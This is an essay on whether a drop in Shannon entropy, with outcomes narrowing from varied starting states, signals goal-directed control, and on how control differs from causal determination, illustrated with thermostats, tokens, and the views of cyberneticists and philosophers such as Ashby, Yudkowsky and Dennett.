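# Entropy Reduction as a Sign of Goal-Directed Control, and How Control Differs from Causal Determination

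## Causal determination, goals and Shannon entropy

A stone thrown across a field and a room with a thermostat both obey causal laws. The speed and angle of the throw, together with gravity and the air, determine where the stone lands, just as the weather, the furnace and the thermostat's switch determine the room's temperature. But only the room seems to have a goal. People say that the furnace lit in order to bring the room to 20 degrees, whereas the stone simply came down where the throw took it.

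Philosophers, biologists and engineers have offered several accounts of that difference, one of them quantitative. The heated room finishes near 20 degrees on cold days and mild days alike, so a wide range of starting conditions has narrowed by the end. The quantitative account expresses this narrowing as a drop in Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty from communication theory, and treats that drop as a sign of goal-directed control.

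### Why explanation by ends looks suspect

An explanation by ends answers a "why" question by naming a result. Aristotle called this result the final cause, "that for the sake of which" a thing happens, and gave the example of health as the cause of a man's walking. The word "teleology" came much later. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) traces it to a 1728 Latin treatise by the philosopher Christian Wolff. A process is goal-directed, or teleological, if its end properly explains it.

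The difficulty is that the room reaches 20 degrees only after the furnace lights, and never does if the fuel runs out, so the warm room can hardly be what makes the furnace light. Von Glasersfeld quotes the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, who found that critics equate teleology with the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization". Nagel called that belief a kind of superstition. Bertrand Russell, whom von Glasersfeld also quotes, had a more practical objection. We can ask of any event what purpose it served or what earlier circumstances caused it, and Russell judged from experience that only the second question leads to scientific knowledge.

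Biologists never gave up the language of purpose, and they have had to answer further complaints about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reports that, besides backwards causation, the biologist Ernst Mayr listed the suspicion that teleology brings in a special life-force, the resulting conflict with mechanistic explanation, and the habit of attributing minds to things that have none. Other critics add that nobody can test teleological claims. The entropy proposal bears most directly on this last complaint, since an investigator can at least measure how widely outcomes spread.

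A naturalistic account has to keep what is useful in talk of ends without letting the future act on the present. It must rest on present or past facts, and it cannot assume a mind or a purpose without explaining it. Such an account is easy to give for the thermostat. The setting of 20 degrees is a present fact about the device, such as the position of a dial, and the device switches the furnace according to the difference between that setting and the temperature it senses. As von Glasersfeld observes, a goal of this kind lies neither outside the mechanism nor in the future. He treats human purposes similarly. A man who jogs for his health does so because past experience has led him to believe that jogging improves health, and he holds this belief before he jogs. Purposive activity would then need "only a special organization of ordinary causal processes", a phrase von Glasersfeld borrows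 from a 1967 encyclopedia.

It remains an open question which organisation that is, and feedback theories of purpose are one family of answers. Accounts also differ on what teleological language is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some naturalists use it to describe purposive patterns of behaviour, which science then has to explain, whereas most want the notion of function itself to be explanatory. Measuring entropy is descriptive, like the first use, because it can show that outcomes cluster, but a further argument is needed to show that the goal explains the clustering.

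### States, ensembles and causal determination

A state is a full description of a system at one moment. A variable is a feature of the state that can take different values, such as the temperature of a room or a stone's distance from its thrower. Many states can share the same value of a variable. For example, a room can be at 15 degrees with the window open or shut.

Causal determination holds when the starting state and the laws of nature together fix the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* calls the world as a whole deterministic if and only if, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes how things go afterward.

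The definition refers to the whole world because a description of anything less could omit something that affects the outcome. In the entry's example, Mary looks up at the night sky, notices a bright star and decides to stay outside longer. The starlight entered the solar system only a day or so before, so even a complete description of the solar system a month earlier would not have been enough to determine her decision. If no influence travels faster than light, one would need the state of everything within a light-month. Everyday lists of causes are incomplete in the same way. The start of a football match on television may be enough to send a man to the fridge for a beer, unless the phone rings with bad news, and nobody can list every such exception.

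Even in a fully deterministic world, the temperature of a room at noon does not determine its temperature at one o'clock, because the starting state also includes the weather, the window and the furnace. Only a description of the starting state that includes everything relevant guarantees a single outcome.

Determinism implies neither predictability nor fatalism, though it is easy to confuse with both. A chaotic system can be deterministic and still be unpredictable to any finite forecaster, because tiny differences in its starting state grow into large ones. Fatalism is the thesis that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Under determinism, each starting state has one outcome, but different starting states may have quite different outcomes, as when a stone thrown harder lands farther away.

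A single throw, or a single afternoon in a heated room, cannot show whether the outcome depends on the starting state. Showing this requires an ensemble, which is a set of possible starting states with a probability for each. The probabilities may reflect how often the states occur over a winter or in trials an experimenter has arranged. Touchette and Lloyd use ensembles in this way in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. They model a controller as a kind of communication channel whose input is the initial state of the controlled system and whose output is the final state. They treat the initial state as a random variable and study how the process changes its probability distribution. Below, X is the starting state and Y is the outcome, each given as the value of whichever variable the investigator has chosen.

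### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Information theory begins with single events. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a certain event carries none and the fall of a fair coin carries one bit. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, lists the requirements that lead to this formula, among them that the information from two independent events should add up. Shannon entropy is the average over all the values a variable can take:

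H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

Suppose a room starts the afternoon at a whole-number temperature from 10 to 17 degrees, with all eight values equally likely. Each value contributes 1/8 × log₂ 8, or three eighths of a bit, so the Shannon entropy is 3 bits. Altair, in *Introduction to abstract entropy*, explains this number through the game *Guess Who?*, in which players identify a face by asking yes-or-no questions. A good question eliminates half of the remaining faces, so it takes three questions to identify one face out of eight.

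Unequal probabilities lower the entropy. If the room starts at 10 degrees on half of all days and the other seven temperatures share the remaining days equally, H(X) is about 2.4 bits. Entropy has a maximum equal to the logarithm of the number of values, which it reaches when all values are equally likely, and it is zero only when one value is certain.

Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty about the outcome that remains, on average, once one knows the starting state:

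H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y|X = x)

Evidence reduces uncertainty on average, but a particular piece of new evidence may increase it, as in the court case example that Cover and Thomas (2006) give in *Elements of Information Theory*. When X is the complete starting state and causal determination holds, H(Y|X), the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, is zero.

Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable tells about the other:

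I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The mutual information I(X;Y) is zero if X and Y are independent and equals H(X) if Y is an exact copy of X. It is symmetric, so it also equals H(X) − H(X|Y). Knowing either the start X or the outcome Y therefore reduces uncertainty about the other by the same amount.

The room's temperature starts at one of eight equally likely values and can change in very different ways over the afternoon. H(X) is 3 bits in every case below, and the other quantities follow from the formulas.

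| What happens during the afternoon | Entropy of the outcome, in bits | Conditional entropy of the outcome given the start, in bits | Mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no heating, the room cools by exactly 2 degrees | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A crude heater brings each pair of neighbouring temperatures to one value, leaving four | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A thermostat brings every start to 20 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |
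| A faulty thermostat leaves the room at 19 or 21 degrees with even odds, whatever the start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| With no heating, the room cools by 2 or 2.5 degrees with even odds, depending on a draught | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| The weather leaves the room at any of eight temperatures with equal odds, whatever the start | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With the working thermostat, the mutual information is zero because the outcome is always 20 degrees, which leaves no uncertainty for the starting temperature to remove. In the draughty room, each starting temperature leads to two possible outcomes that no other starting temperature leads to. This gives sixteen equally likely outcomes, so the entropy of the outcome is 4 bits.

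### Three kinds of transition

Touchette and Lloyd sort processes into three classes by their effect on H(X). A one-to-one transition sends each starting state to a different outcome and leaves the entropy unchanged. Permutations are one-to-one, and so are shifts, such as the unheated room cooling by exactly 2 degrees. A many-to-one transition maps a set of starting states to a smaller set of outcomes, which lowers the entropy of an ensemble drawn from those states. Physicists call such a process dissipative. A one-to-many transition leaves the outcome of at least one starting state to chance, which can raise the entropy. Touchette and Lloyd note that this may happen in practice because the controller's machinery is too imprecise or because something outside its control interferes.

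"Can raise" is the right wording, because a process may scatter its outcomes and merge its starts at the same time. The symmetry of mutual information gives an exact account of how the two effects combine:

H(X) − H(Y) = H(X|Y) − H(Y|X)

On the right, H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the start that remains once the outcome is known, so it measures how much of the difference between starts the process has erased. H(Y|X) measures how much scatter the process has added. Both are zero for a one-to-one transition. The working thermostat erases 3 bits and adds none. The faulty one erases 3 bits and adds 1, so entropy still falls by 2 bits even though chance affects every outcome. The draught erases nothing and adds 1 bit, so entropy rises. In the last case in the table, the weather erases 3 bits and adds 3, so entropy is unchanged, as it would be in a one-to-one shift, though the two processes are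 otherwise different. A fall in entropy therefore requires some merging of starting states, but merging can also occur when entropy stays constant.

A positive H(Y|X) is not evidence against determinism either. Touchette and Lloyd show that one can always represent a noisy transition as a deterministic one with an extra variable, Z, which the controller neither observes nor controls. Z selects which deterministic transition occurs, so anyone who knew both X and Z could infer the outcome with certainty. For the unheated room, Z is the draught. The scatter in the room's final temperature may arise only because the chosen X excludes the draught.

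Something similar holds for merging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many physical theories, if deterministic at all, are deterministic in both directions, so the present state fixes the past as well as the future. Under such laws, two different complete states can never lead to the same complete state. In the heated room, different starting states lead to the same final state only in terms of air temperature. A colder start burns more fuel and leaves less in the tank, which is one reason why physical laws constrain what it takes to lower entropy.

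The Shannon entropy of a chosen variable, such as a thermometer reading, depends only on the probabilities of its values, and *The Physics of Information* (2007) notes that such an entropy need not correspond to a thermodynamic one. Thermodynamic entropy is a property of a whole physical system. In the simplest case that *Contrasting thermodynamic and hydrodynamic entropy* (2024) gives, it equals Boltzmann's constant times the logarithm of the number of equally probable microscopic configurations. So if the Shannon entropy of the thermometer reading falls by 3 bits, that does not mean that the thermodynamic entropy of the house, the furnace and the fuel has fallen.

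## The proposal: many starting points, few outcomes

Suppose a room starts the afternoon at any whole-number temperature from 5 to 20 degrees, with all sixteen equally likely, and a thermostat always leaves it at 19 or 20 degrees, each half the time. The entropy of the starting state, H(X), is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. The entropy of the outcome, H(Y), is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The entropy reduction is H(X) − H(Y), or 3 bits. The proposal is to treat a positive entropy reduction as a sign of control. Control means bringing a variable to a goal value, or keeping it near one, despite varied starting states and disturbances such as a cold wind.

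A single run is not enough to measure entropy reduction, because entropy is a property of an ensemble of runs. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) illustrates this with a car. A single trip does not show that the car drives itself. An observer may attribute a goal to the car only after it has reached its destination from arbitrary starting points and through varying traffic.

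### Sufficient, necessary or only evidence

The boldest version of the proposal treats entropy reduction as sufficient for control, so control is present wherever H(Y) is lower than H(X). Another version treats it as necessary, so nothing counts as control unless it narrows the outcomes, though some processes that narrow them may not be control. The most cautious version treats entropy reduction as evidence that makes control more probable, by an amount that depends on how often entropy would fall that much without control.

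Samengo argues that entropy reduction is both sufficient and necessary for goal-oriented behaviour, writing that the two are "in a one-to-one correspondence". The argument for necessity is that goal-directed agents reach their goals from many initial conditions and get around obstacles, so many starting states lead to one final state and entropy falls. The final state need not be strictly unique. A footballer may put the ball anywhere in a goal 24 feet wide and 8 feet high, and players sometimes score own goals, but Samengo judges this leeway far too small to offset the drop in entropy, since the ball could have been anywhere in the stadium.

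The argument for sufficiency is that whenever the outcomes fall within a small set, an observer can name that set as the goal. This makes sufficiency easy to defend, but only because it takes so little to ascribe a goal. It does not show that anything in the process senses the goal or corrects towards it.

Even a perfectly reliable sign of control would not show where the controller is, as Samengo's own example of Maxwell's demon illustrates. The demon is an imaginary creature that operates a door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, so the gas ends up in the left chamber however it started. The entropy of the gas falls, and Samengo accepts that one may therefore describe the gas as wanting to shrink, even though the demon is doing the steering. Samengo also concedes that observers do not in practice attribute purposes to everything that loses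 entropy. They do so when they can see no source for the order, or when the source would take too much effort to track.

The evidential version depends on how often entropy falls in controlled processes compared with uncontrolled ones. Suppose that 90% of controlled rooms and 10% of uncontrolled ones show a fall of 3 bits or more. Such a fall multiplies the odds of control by nine, so odds of one to three become three to one. This version is also harder to refute. A single uncontrolled process that lowers entropy is a counterexample to the claim that a fall is sufficient for control, and a single controlled process that does not lower it is a counterexample to the claim that a fall is necessary. The evidential version fails only if uncontrolled processes lower entropy about as often as controlled ones do.

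### From feedback to bits

The proposal came from more than one author. Touchette and Lloyd suggest that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, with his demon, was probably the first to imagine a device that uses information about the particles of a gas to reduce its entropy. But Maxwell was concerned with the second law of thermodynamics, and others made the link between entropy reduction and purpose.

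In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to make purpose a respectable concept by classifying an object's behaviour only by its inputs and outputs. The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering describes the essay as central to the founding of cybernetics, a field concerned with complex systems that flourished from the late 1940s into the 1960s.

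Their classification first separates active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy for what it does, from passive behaviour, such as that of a thrown object. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the object's remaining distance from the goal guides what it does next, as with a torpedo that seeks its target. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for the snake to correct.

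Rosenblueth and colleagues did not measure entropy, but their examples can be used to test the proposal. They deny that a clock is purposeful, because it moves towards no specific final condition. Clocks set to different times still show different times an hour later, so their entropy does not fall. A roulette wheel, which they describe as designed precisely for purposelessness, has outcomes that stay spread over all the pockets. Target-seeking torpedoes launched in many directions converge on one ship. Entropy therefore falls only for the torpedoes, the one device of the three that Rosenblueth and colleagues classify as purposeful.

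The two criteria can also give different results. Measuring entropy reduction does not check where the energy comes from, so passive behaviour can meet that criterion. Negative feedback can fail to narrow the range of outcomes. If a machine that follows a moving light overshoots badly, each correction may be larger than the last, and the machine swings more and more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. As the patient lifts a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more until the water spills. The patient certainly has a goal, but the hand's position becomes less settled as the glass nears the mouth.

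"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that teleology, as it defines the term, "is not opposed to determinism, but to non-teleology", and that both kinds of system can be deterministic. A measure of purpose therefore does not need to find gaps in causation.

Two books of the following decade shifted attention from feedback to the range of circumstances in which a process would reach its end. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff analysed purposive behaviour as a match between an organism's response and its surroundings that would still have led to the same end if circumstances had differed within some range. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), used the word "plasticity" for the ability to reach one goal by different causal chains under different conditions. Both ideas depend on what would have happened from other starting points, which a single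 success cannot show.

W. Ross Ashby gave a way to count those possibilities in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He defined the variety of a set as the number of distinct elements in it, or the base-2 logarithm of that number. The room's starting temperatures have a variety of 4 bits and its outcomes a variety of 1 bit. These equal their Shannon entropies because the values are equally likely. The two measures differ when the probabilities are unequal. If the thermostat left the room at 20 degrees on nine days out of ten and at 19 on the tenth, the variety of the outcome would still be 1 bit, but its Shannon entropy would be about 0.47 bits. Ashby used variety to study how far a regulator can keep disturbances from affecting an outcome, and derived a limit that applies to any regulator.

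Touchette and Lloyd treat control as moving a system from an unknown initial state to a desired one, typically to decrease uncertainty about its variables. They use entropy reduction to measure how well a controller performs. But they calculate the effect of a known controller, whereas the proposal is to infer a controller from the effect. Their calculation does not establish that inference, because something other than a controller could produce the same effect. Samengo's essay goes further and expressly offers entropy reduction as a test for goals.

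*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) makes a closely related proposal without using entropy. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from a large set of configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a small target set, and keeps doing so despite perturbations along the way. If the starting states are spread evenly over N configurations and the outcomes over M, the entropy reduction is log₂(N/M). For the room, this is log₂(16/2), or 3 bits.

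Flint's requirement about perturbations can exclude systems that a comparison of start and finish cannot. Imagine a heater that reads the thermometer at noon, calculates how much fuel will bring the room to 20 degrees, and burns that amount without checking again. When nothing disturbs the room, the heater removes as much entropy as a thermostat, so measurements taken only on such days cannot distinguish the two. But if somebody opens a window at one o'clock, the room ends up cold, and the heater fails Flint's requirement.

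Flint also counts a growing tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. In that classification, a system can converge on a small target set without being a goal-directed agent.

### The argument and its weak points

The reasoning behind the proposal has four steps:

1. Control means reaching the goal from varied starting states.
2. A process that reaches a goal from varied starting states narrows the spread of outcomes.
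3. Merely causal processes do not in general narrow it.
4. So narrowing indicates control.

The first two steps, if true, make narrowing necessary for control. Inferring control from narrowing depends on the further claim that merely causal processes, in which nothing steers towards a goal, do not in general narrow their outcomes. The words "in general" allow exceptions. If even a few such processes narrow their outcomes, entropy reduction can be evidence of control but not sufficient for it.

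Defining control in terms of varied starting states leaves out cases in which only the disturbances vary. If a room begins every afternoon at exactly 20 degrees and a thermostat holds it there through storms and heat waves, H(X) and H(Y) are both zero. There is no entropy reduction, although the thermostat may have been counteracting disturbances all day.

A different objection is that reaching a goal need not narrow the outcomes, since some goals are broad. A dealer who shuffles a pack of cards aims to produce a wide spread of orders, and succeeds by doing so. The amount of narrowing also depends on what the investigator chooses to measure and which starting states are included. The thermostat that removes 3 bits of entropy over a winter removes none during a mild spell when the room is equally likely to start at 19 or 20 degrees.

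Most of the dispute concerns merely causal processes. Flint observes that physical systems in general do not move toward a target. For example, nudging one moving billiard ball usually changes where the balls come to rest, and a nudged satellite does not return to its old orbit. A random state of a Rubik's Cube takes about 65 bits to specify, according to *Introduction to abstract entropy*. A person who can solve any scrambled cube reduces the entropy from 65 bits to zero. Someone who performs the same fixed list of twenty turns on every cube, without looking, does not reduce it at all, because each scramble leads to a different result. This is true even though the starting scramble and the turns completely determine each result, and even though the list may happen to solve one particular cube.

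*The Causal Second Law* (2026) adds a theoretical argument on this side. It considers the limiting case in which, in David Hume's words, "the same cause always produces the same effect". A cause such as striking a match can occur through many arrangements of molecules. If the match always lights, each of those arrangements must develop into one in which the match is alight. Provided the number of distinct arrangements does not shrink as they develop, the effect can occur in at least as many physical ways as the cause. An entropy that counts those ways therefore cannot decrease from cause to effect.

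This gives the proposal only limited help, because the same reasoning applies to a thermostat, which brings different starting states to the same outcome only in air temperature. Counting physical arrangements therefore cannot separate control from mere causation. Any difference has to appear in the variable the investigator chose.

Ashby's work gives a reason to doubt the premise at the level of chosen variables. A deterministic transformation is either one-to-one or many-to-one, so it can lower the variety of a set but never raise it. Ashby's "law of experience" extends the point to machines that receive inputs. Identical machines given the same inputs tend to end up in the same states, wherever they began. Such machines lose information about their starting states whether or not they have goals.

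Some narrowing is expected even without a goal. If each of sixteen starting states is assigned an outcome at random from the same sixteen, and the assignment is then kept fixed, the result is a deterministic process with no purpose. On average, it reaches only about ten of the sixteen outcomes and entropy falls by about 0.8 bits, so a fall of half a bit would be unremarkable. A fall of 3 bits or more, such as the thermostat's, would happen in fewer than one in a billion of these assignments.

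That would be overwhelming evidence of control if random assignments were a fair sample of what happens without control, but they are not. A marble released anywhere in a bowl settles at the bottom, and cups of tea at different temperatures all cool to the temperature of the kitchen. Nothing senses or corrects anything in these cases, so such passive convergence is a counterexample to the claim that convergence is sufficient for control. How much it weakens the evidential version depends on how common it is among the processes an investigator might be looking at.

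### Scoring a single outcome

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, also measures steering in bits, but does so relative to a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. For a finite set of possible outcomes, the score of an outcome y is

−log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as y ÷ number of possible outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes are at least as good, so the score is −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. This formula can score a single outcome, for which entropy reduction is undefined.

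Suppose the occupant wants the room as close to 20 degrees as possible, and the possible outcomes are the sixteen temperatures from 5 to 20. The two measures then give quite different results.

| What happens | Entropy reduction, in bits | Yudkowsky's score, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A thermostat brings every start to 19 or 20 degrees with even odds | 3 | 3 or 4 |
| An air conditioner stuck at full power brings every start to 5 or 6 degrees with even odds | 3 | 0 or about 0.1 |
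| The temperature stays where it started | 0 | Between 0 and 4, about 1.2 on average |
| On one afternoon, a warm wind brings an unheated room to 20 degrees | Undefined | 4 |

The stuck air conditioner narrows the outcomes as much as the thermostat does, but around the wrong temperature. Only a measure that includes the goal can distinguish the two. The warm wind, however, gets the highest possible score by luck, as repeated trials would show. Flint draws a related contrast between his focus on a system's robustness to perturbations and Yudkowsky's focus on how improbable the final configuration is.

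Yudkowsky intends the score to measure how surprising an outcome at least this good would be if nothing were optimising. Picking one of the sixteen temperatures at random gives a score of 3 bits or more one time in eight. With enough possible outcomes, a score of 20 bits or more would come up by chance about once in a million tries. He concludes that highly optimised events are strong evidence of an optimising process.

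A reader's comment below the essay points out that this reasoning is incomplete, because the investigator has to know how probable the outcome would be with control as well as without it. Suppose the investigator knew that any optimiser at work would score at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits would then count against an optimiser, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

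When nobody knows the preference ordering, even a random-looking string of thirty coin flips might be exactly what some mind wanted. Yudkowsky replies that assuming such a mind exists is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of everything observed by more than the length needed to state what the mind wants and how powerful it is. This rule is stricter than Samengo's, which lets an observer define the goal by the values that the outcomes turn out to have.

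The proposal also rules out some cases of perfect regularity. If a coin always comes up heads, its outcome has zero entropy, but saying that the coin wants to come up heads adds nothing. In Yudkowsky's view, describing a system in terms of optimisation is better than explaining it mechanically when people can disturb the system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. If the windows open and close unpredictably all day, people in the room may be unable to say when the furnace will light but can still predict roughly 20 degrees by evening. Yudkowsky calls this an epistemic criterion, since it depends on what the observer can work out. An observer able to calculate every movement of the switch, the flame and the air would not need to mention a goal, though the room would still end the day at the same temperature.

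## Why being determined is different from being controlled

If deterministic laws hold, the complete state of a heated room at noon fixes everything that happens in it by evening. The same is true of the unheated room next door. If "controlled" only meant "fixed by what came before", both rooms would be equally controlled.

The entropy proposal avoids this result because it measures H(X) − H(Y), which is how much narrower the spread of outcomes is than the spread of starting states. Determination instead concerns H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows the starting state.

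### Four rules for moving a token

Imagine a token on a ring of eight squares, numbered 1 to 8. It is equally likely to start on any of them, so H(X) is 3 bits. A player then moves it once, following one of these rules.

| Rule for the move | Uncertainty about the outcome given the start, in bits | Entropy reduction, in bits | Uncertainty about the start given the outcome, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
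| Move one square clockwise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to square 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Roll an eight-sided die and move to the square with that number | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Toss a coin and move to square 1 for heads or square 2 for tails | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Moving clockwise and moving to square 1 are both deterministic, but moving clockwise removes no entropy, while moving to square 1 removes all of it. The die and coin rules both involve chance, but only the coin rule lowers the entropy. So we can't infer whether a process narrows its outcomes from whether it is deterministic, or vice versa.

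The two quantities are related, however. Knowing the start cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain, so H(Y) is never smaller than H(Y|X). Entropy reduction therefore cannot exceed H(X) − H(Y|X). Removing chance raises this limit but does not by itself narrow the outcomes. A rule that adds 1 bit of chance to every move can remove at most 2 of the 3 bits, as the coin rule does. Another rule with the same amount of chance may remove none. If the player leaves the token in place for heads and moves it one square clockwise for tails, the token is still equally likely to finish anywhere.

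### What the outcome no longer shows about the start

The columns of the table obey the same identity as the heated and unheated rooms:

H(X) − H(Y) = H(X|Y) − H(Y|X)

It holds because we can count the joint uncertainty about the start and the outcome in two ways. Counting the start first gives H(X) + H(Y|X), counting the outcome first gives H(Y) + H(X|Y), and the totals must be equal. Under the coin rule, these totals are 3 + 1 bits and 1 + 3 bits, and the entropy reduction is 3 − 1, or 2 bits.

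In a deterministic process H(Y|X) is zero, so the entropy reduction is H(X|Y), the information about the start that the outcome no longer carries. In *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011) show that any measure of this loss must be a constant multiple of H(X) − H(Y) if it adds up over successive stages of a process, averages by probability when a coin decides between two processes, and changes only slightly when the process changes slightly. The loss is never negative, because a deterministic process "cannot create new information" (*Entropy and Diversity*, 2020).

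How much information a process loses depends on the ensemble of starting states as well as the rule. Baez and colleagues consider a process that takes two states, a and b, to a single state c. If a and b are equally likely, the process loses 1 bit. If the process is certain to start in a, it loses nothing, because anyone who sees c can infer a.

Entropy reduction equals lost information only when the process involves no chance. Fullwood and Parzygnat (2021) point out in *The information loss of a stochastic map* that for a random process H(X) − H(Y) can be negative, which makes no sense for a loss. They correct this by adding H(Y|X), which gives H(X|Y) again. For the die, the corrected loss is 3 − 3 + 3 = 3 bits, although the entropy does not change.

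Even the corrected loss must be interpreted carefully when a process has several stages. Suppose that the token always starts on square 1, a coin toss sends it to square 1 or 2, and the player then puts it back on square 1. Putting it back loses 1 bit of information about the coin toss. The process as a whole loses no information about the start, because the starting square was never uncertain. Fullwood and Parzygnat prove that the losses of the stages add up to the loss of the whole process when the start and the end together reveal the state in between, which they don't here. For the same reason, comparing noon with evening can fail to show that a thermostat cancelled several gusts in between.

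The identity supports the proposal in one respect, because it shows that an entropy-based measure of control is not just a measure of determinism. It also makes precise the ordinary idea that when something is controlled, the result should not depend on where things began.

The identity does not show how the information was lost or whether the result was anyone's goal. Suppose that one of eight equally likely letters is lying on a desk. A fire that would turn any of them into the same grey ash removes 3 bits of entropy. A secretary who checks which letter is there and replaces it with the one the manager needs to sign also removes 3 bits, but only the secretary has a goal and acts according to which letter is there. Several philosophers have tried to describe this difference by comparing control, causation and information.

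### Control needs feedback

Everyday explanations make causation and control easy to confuse. *Causation, Control, and the Evolution of Complexity* observes that almost any grammatical sentence linking a noun and a verb to an event can be taken as a causal explanation. For example, a ball rolled because John kicked it, and John kicked it because he wanted to score. The first "because" refers to a physical push and the second to a purpose. Pattee, the paper's author, considers this dependence on natural language the main weakness of the concept of causation, and doubts that scientists ever needed the concept to discover the laws of nature.

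The philosopher Daniel Dennett keeps the concept of causal determination but separates it from control. In his view, everything under someone's control has causes, but so do many things that nobody controls. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, supports the distinction with ballistic trajectories and remote control. A person firing a gun controls where it points and when it goes off. Once the bullet has left the barrel, gravity, wind and its own momentum still determine its path, but nobody can steer it. The pilot of a remote-controlled aircraft can keep steering after launch, which Dennett stresses depends on feedback. If the video link fails, the pilot's movements of the stick still cause the aircraft to turn, but the pilot can bring it to the runway only by luck.

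Measuring entropy usually leads to the same conclusion as Dennett's examples. Bullets fired in eight different directions land in eight different places, whereas a pilot can bring an aircraft to one runway from eight directions. But the agreement depends on how the shots are set up. If eight marksmen stand in a circle around a target and one of them, chosen at random, hits the bullseye, the bullet starts in one of eight places and finishes in one, so the entropy of its position falls by 3 bits during the flight. Yet nothing controls the bullet during the flight. The marksman controlled its direction beforehand, by matching it to the place the shot came from. The fall in entropy therefore correctly suggests that there was control, but an investigator would be wrong to look for it in the period when entropy fell. An unexpected crosswind would reveal the mistake, because the bullet would miss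 and nothing would correct its course.

This example also shows how strict Dennett's requirement is. Engineers call it open-loop control when a device acts without checking the state of the thing it controls, as a toaster on a timer does. Dennett's argument applies most clearly to control during the process, when something can still detect an error and respond to it.

Dennett uses the distinction to answer a familiar argument about free will. Philosophics' *Moral Responsibility* (2022) reproduces part of his exchange with the philosopher Gregg Caruso, who holds that the way people are is ultimately the result of factors beyond their control. Dennett replies that this is true only of people who were unable to become autonomous as they grew up. He says the difference between them and everyone else is obvious "once you divorce the idea of control from the idea of causation". A person's past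 does not control that person, because the past gets no feedback about what the person is doing and cannot adjust anything in response. A reasonably normal past contains the causes that made the person capable of self-control.

Suppose an engineer designs and installs a thermostat, then dies the following week. Another engineer installs an identical device but watches the room over a network and changes the setting whenever the occupants complain. Both engineers are among the causes of every later temperature, but only the living one controls it, since the dead one can do nothing if the sensor drifts. Given a complete enough description of the initial conditions, the conditional entropy H(Y|X) might be zero in both cases, so we cannot tell which engineer has control from whether the temperature is determined.

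An incompatibilist, who believes that determinism rules out free will, can accept all of this and still object. Caruso's premise is that people do not control the past, and that under determinism the past and the laws of nature together settle what they do. He does not claim in it that the past controls anybody. A man swept down a river is not under the river's control in Dennett's sense, since the river has no information about him, but he still does not control where he goes. The incompatibilist can even grant that determined people control their actions in the everyday sense, and still deny that such control is enough for them to deserve praise or blame.

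Measuring entropy cannot settle that dispute. A thermostat whose owner chose 20 degrees after long thought removes as many bits of entropy as one whose dial stuck at 20 in the factory, given the same winter days. The measurement helps show whether something brings the room to a temperature, which is the kind of control Dennett has in mind, but not where that goal came from. The incompatibilist's objection is about the origin of goals and characters, so the measurement leaves the objection as strong as before.

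The origin of a goal does matter to Dennett when another agent is involved. The writer Sam Harris has said that a puppet is free as long as it loves its strings. Dennett agrees, but adds that loving one's strings includes protecting them from anyone who might pull them, which requires keeping one's thinking private. The threat to autonomy is a rival controller who can observe a person and respond, like a card player who has seen an opponent's hand. On this account, autonomy does not require indeterminism or complete unpredictability.

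### Intentions that guide and causes that trigger

A wink and a blink both close the eyelid, but only the wink is intentional. Collier uses this pair in *Dynamics in Action*, a 2002 review of Alicia Juarrero's book of the same title, to introduce the problem the book addresses. Philosophers had often treated an intention as a cause like a cue striking a billiard ball, which acts only at the moment of contact. Juarrero argues that carrying out a plan requires a cause that "persists throughout the performance of the act" and directs it to completion.

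Juarrero borrows two terms from communication theory to describe how fully an intention carries through into behaviour. Equivocation is the information at the source that doesn't reach the receiver, and noise is the information at the receiver that didn't come from the source. If X is an intention and Y is the behaviour that follows, the equivocation is H(X|Y) and the noise is H(Y|X). For Juarrero, behaviour counts as action only if it flows without equivocation from the meaningful content of the intention.

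The advantage over a simple causal theory shows up in what philosophers call wayward causal chains, where an intention produces the intended sort of result by the wrong route. Suppose that a dinner guest has agreed to signal by knocking over a wine glass, to the left for "go" and to the right for "wait", and that each message is equally likely. If the guest does this deliberately, the direction of the fall carries 1 bit about the intention, with no noise or equivocation. But if the plan makes the guest so nervous that a trembling hand knocks the glass over in a random direction, the direction carries no information about what the guest meant to signal, with 1 bit of equivocation and 1 bit of noise. The intention causes the spill in both cases, but the information measures distinguish the deliberate signal from the accident.

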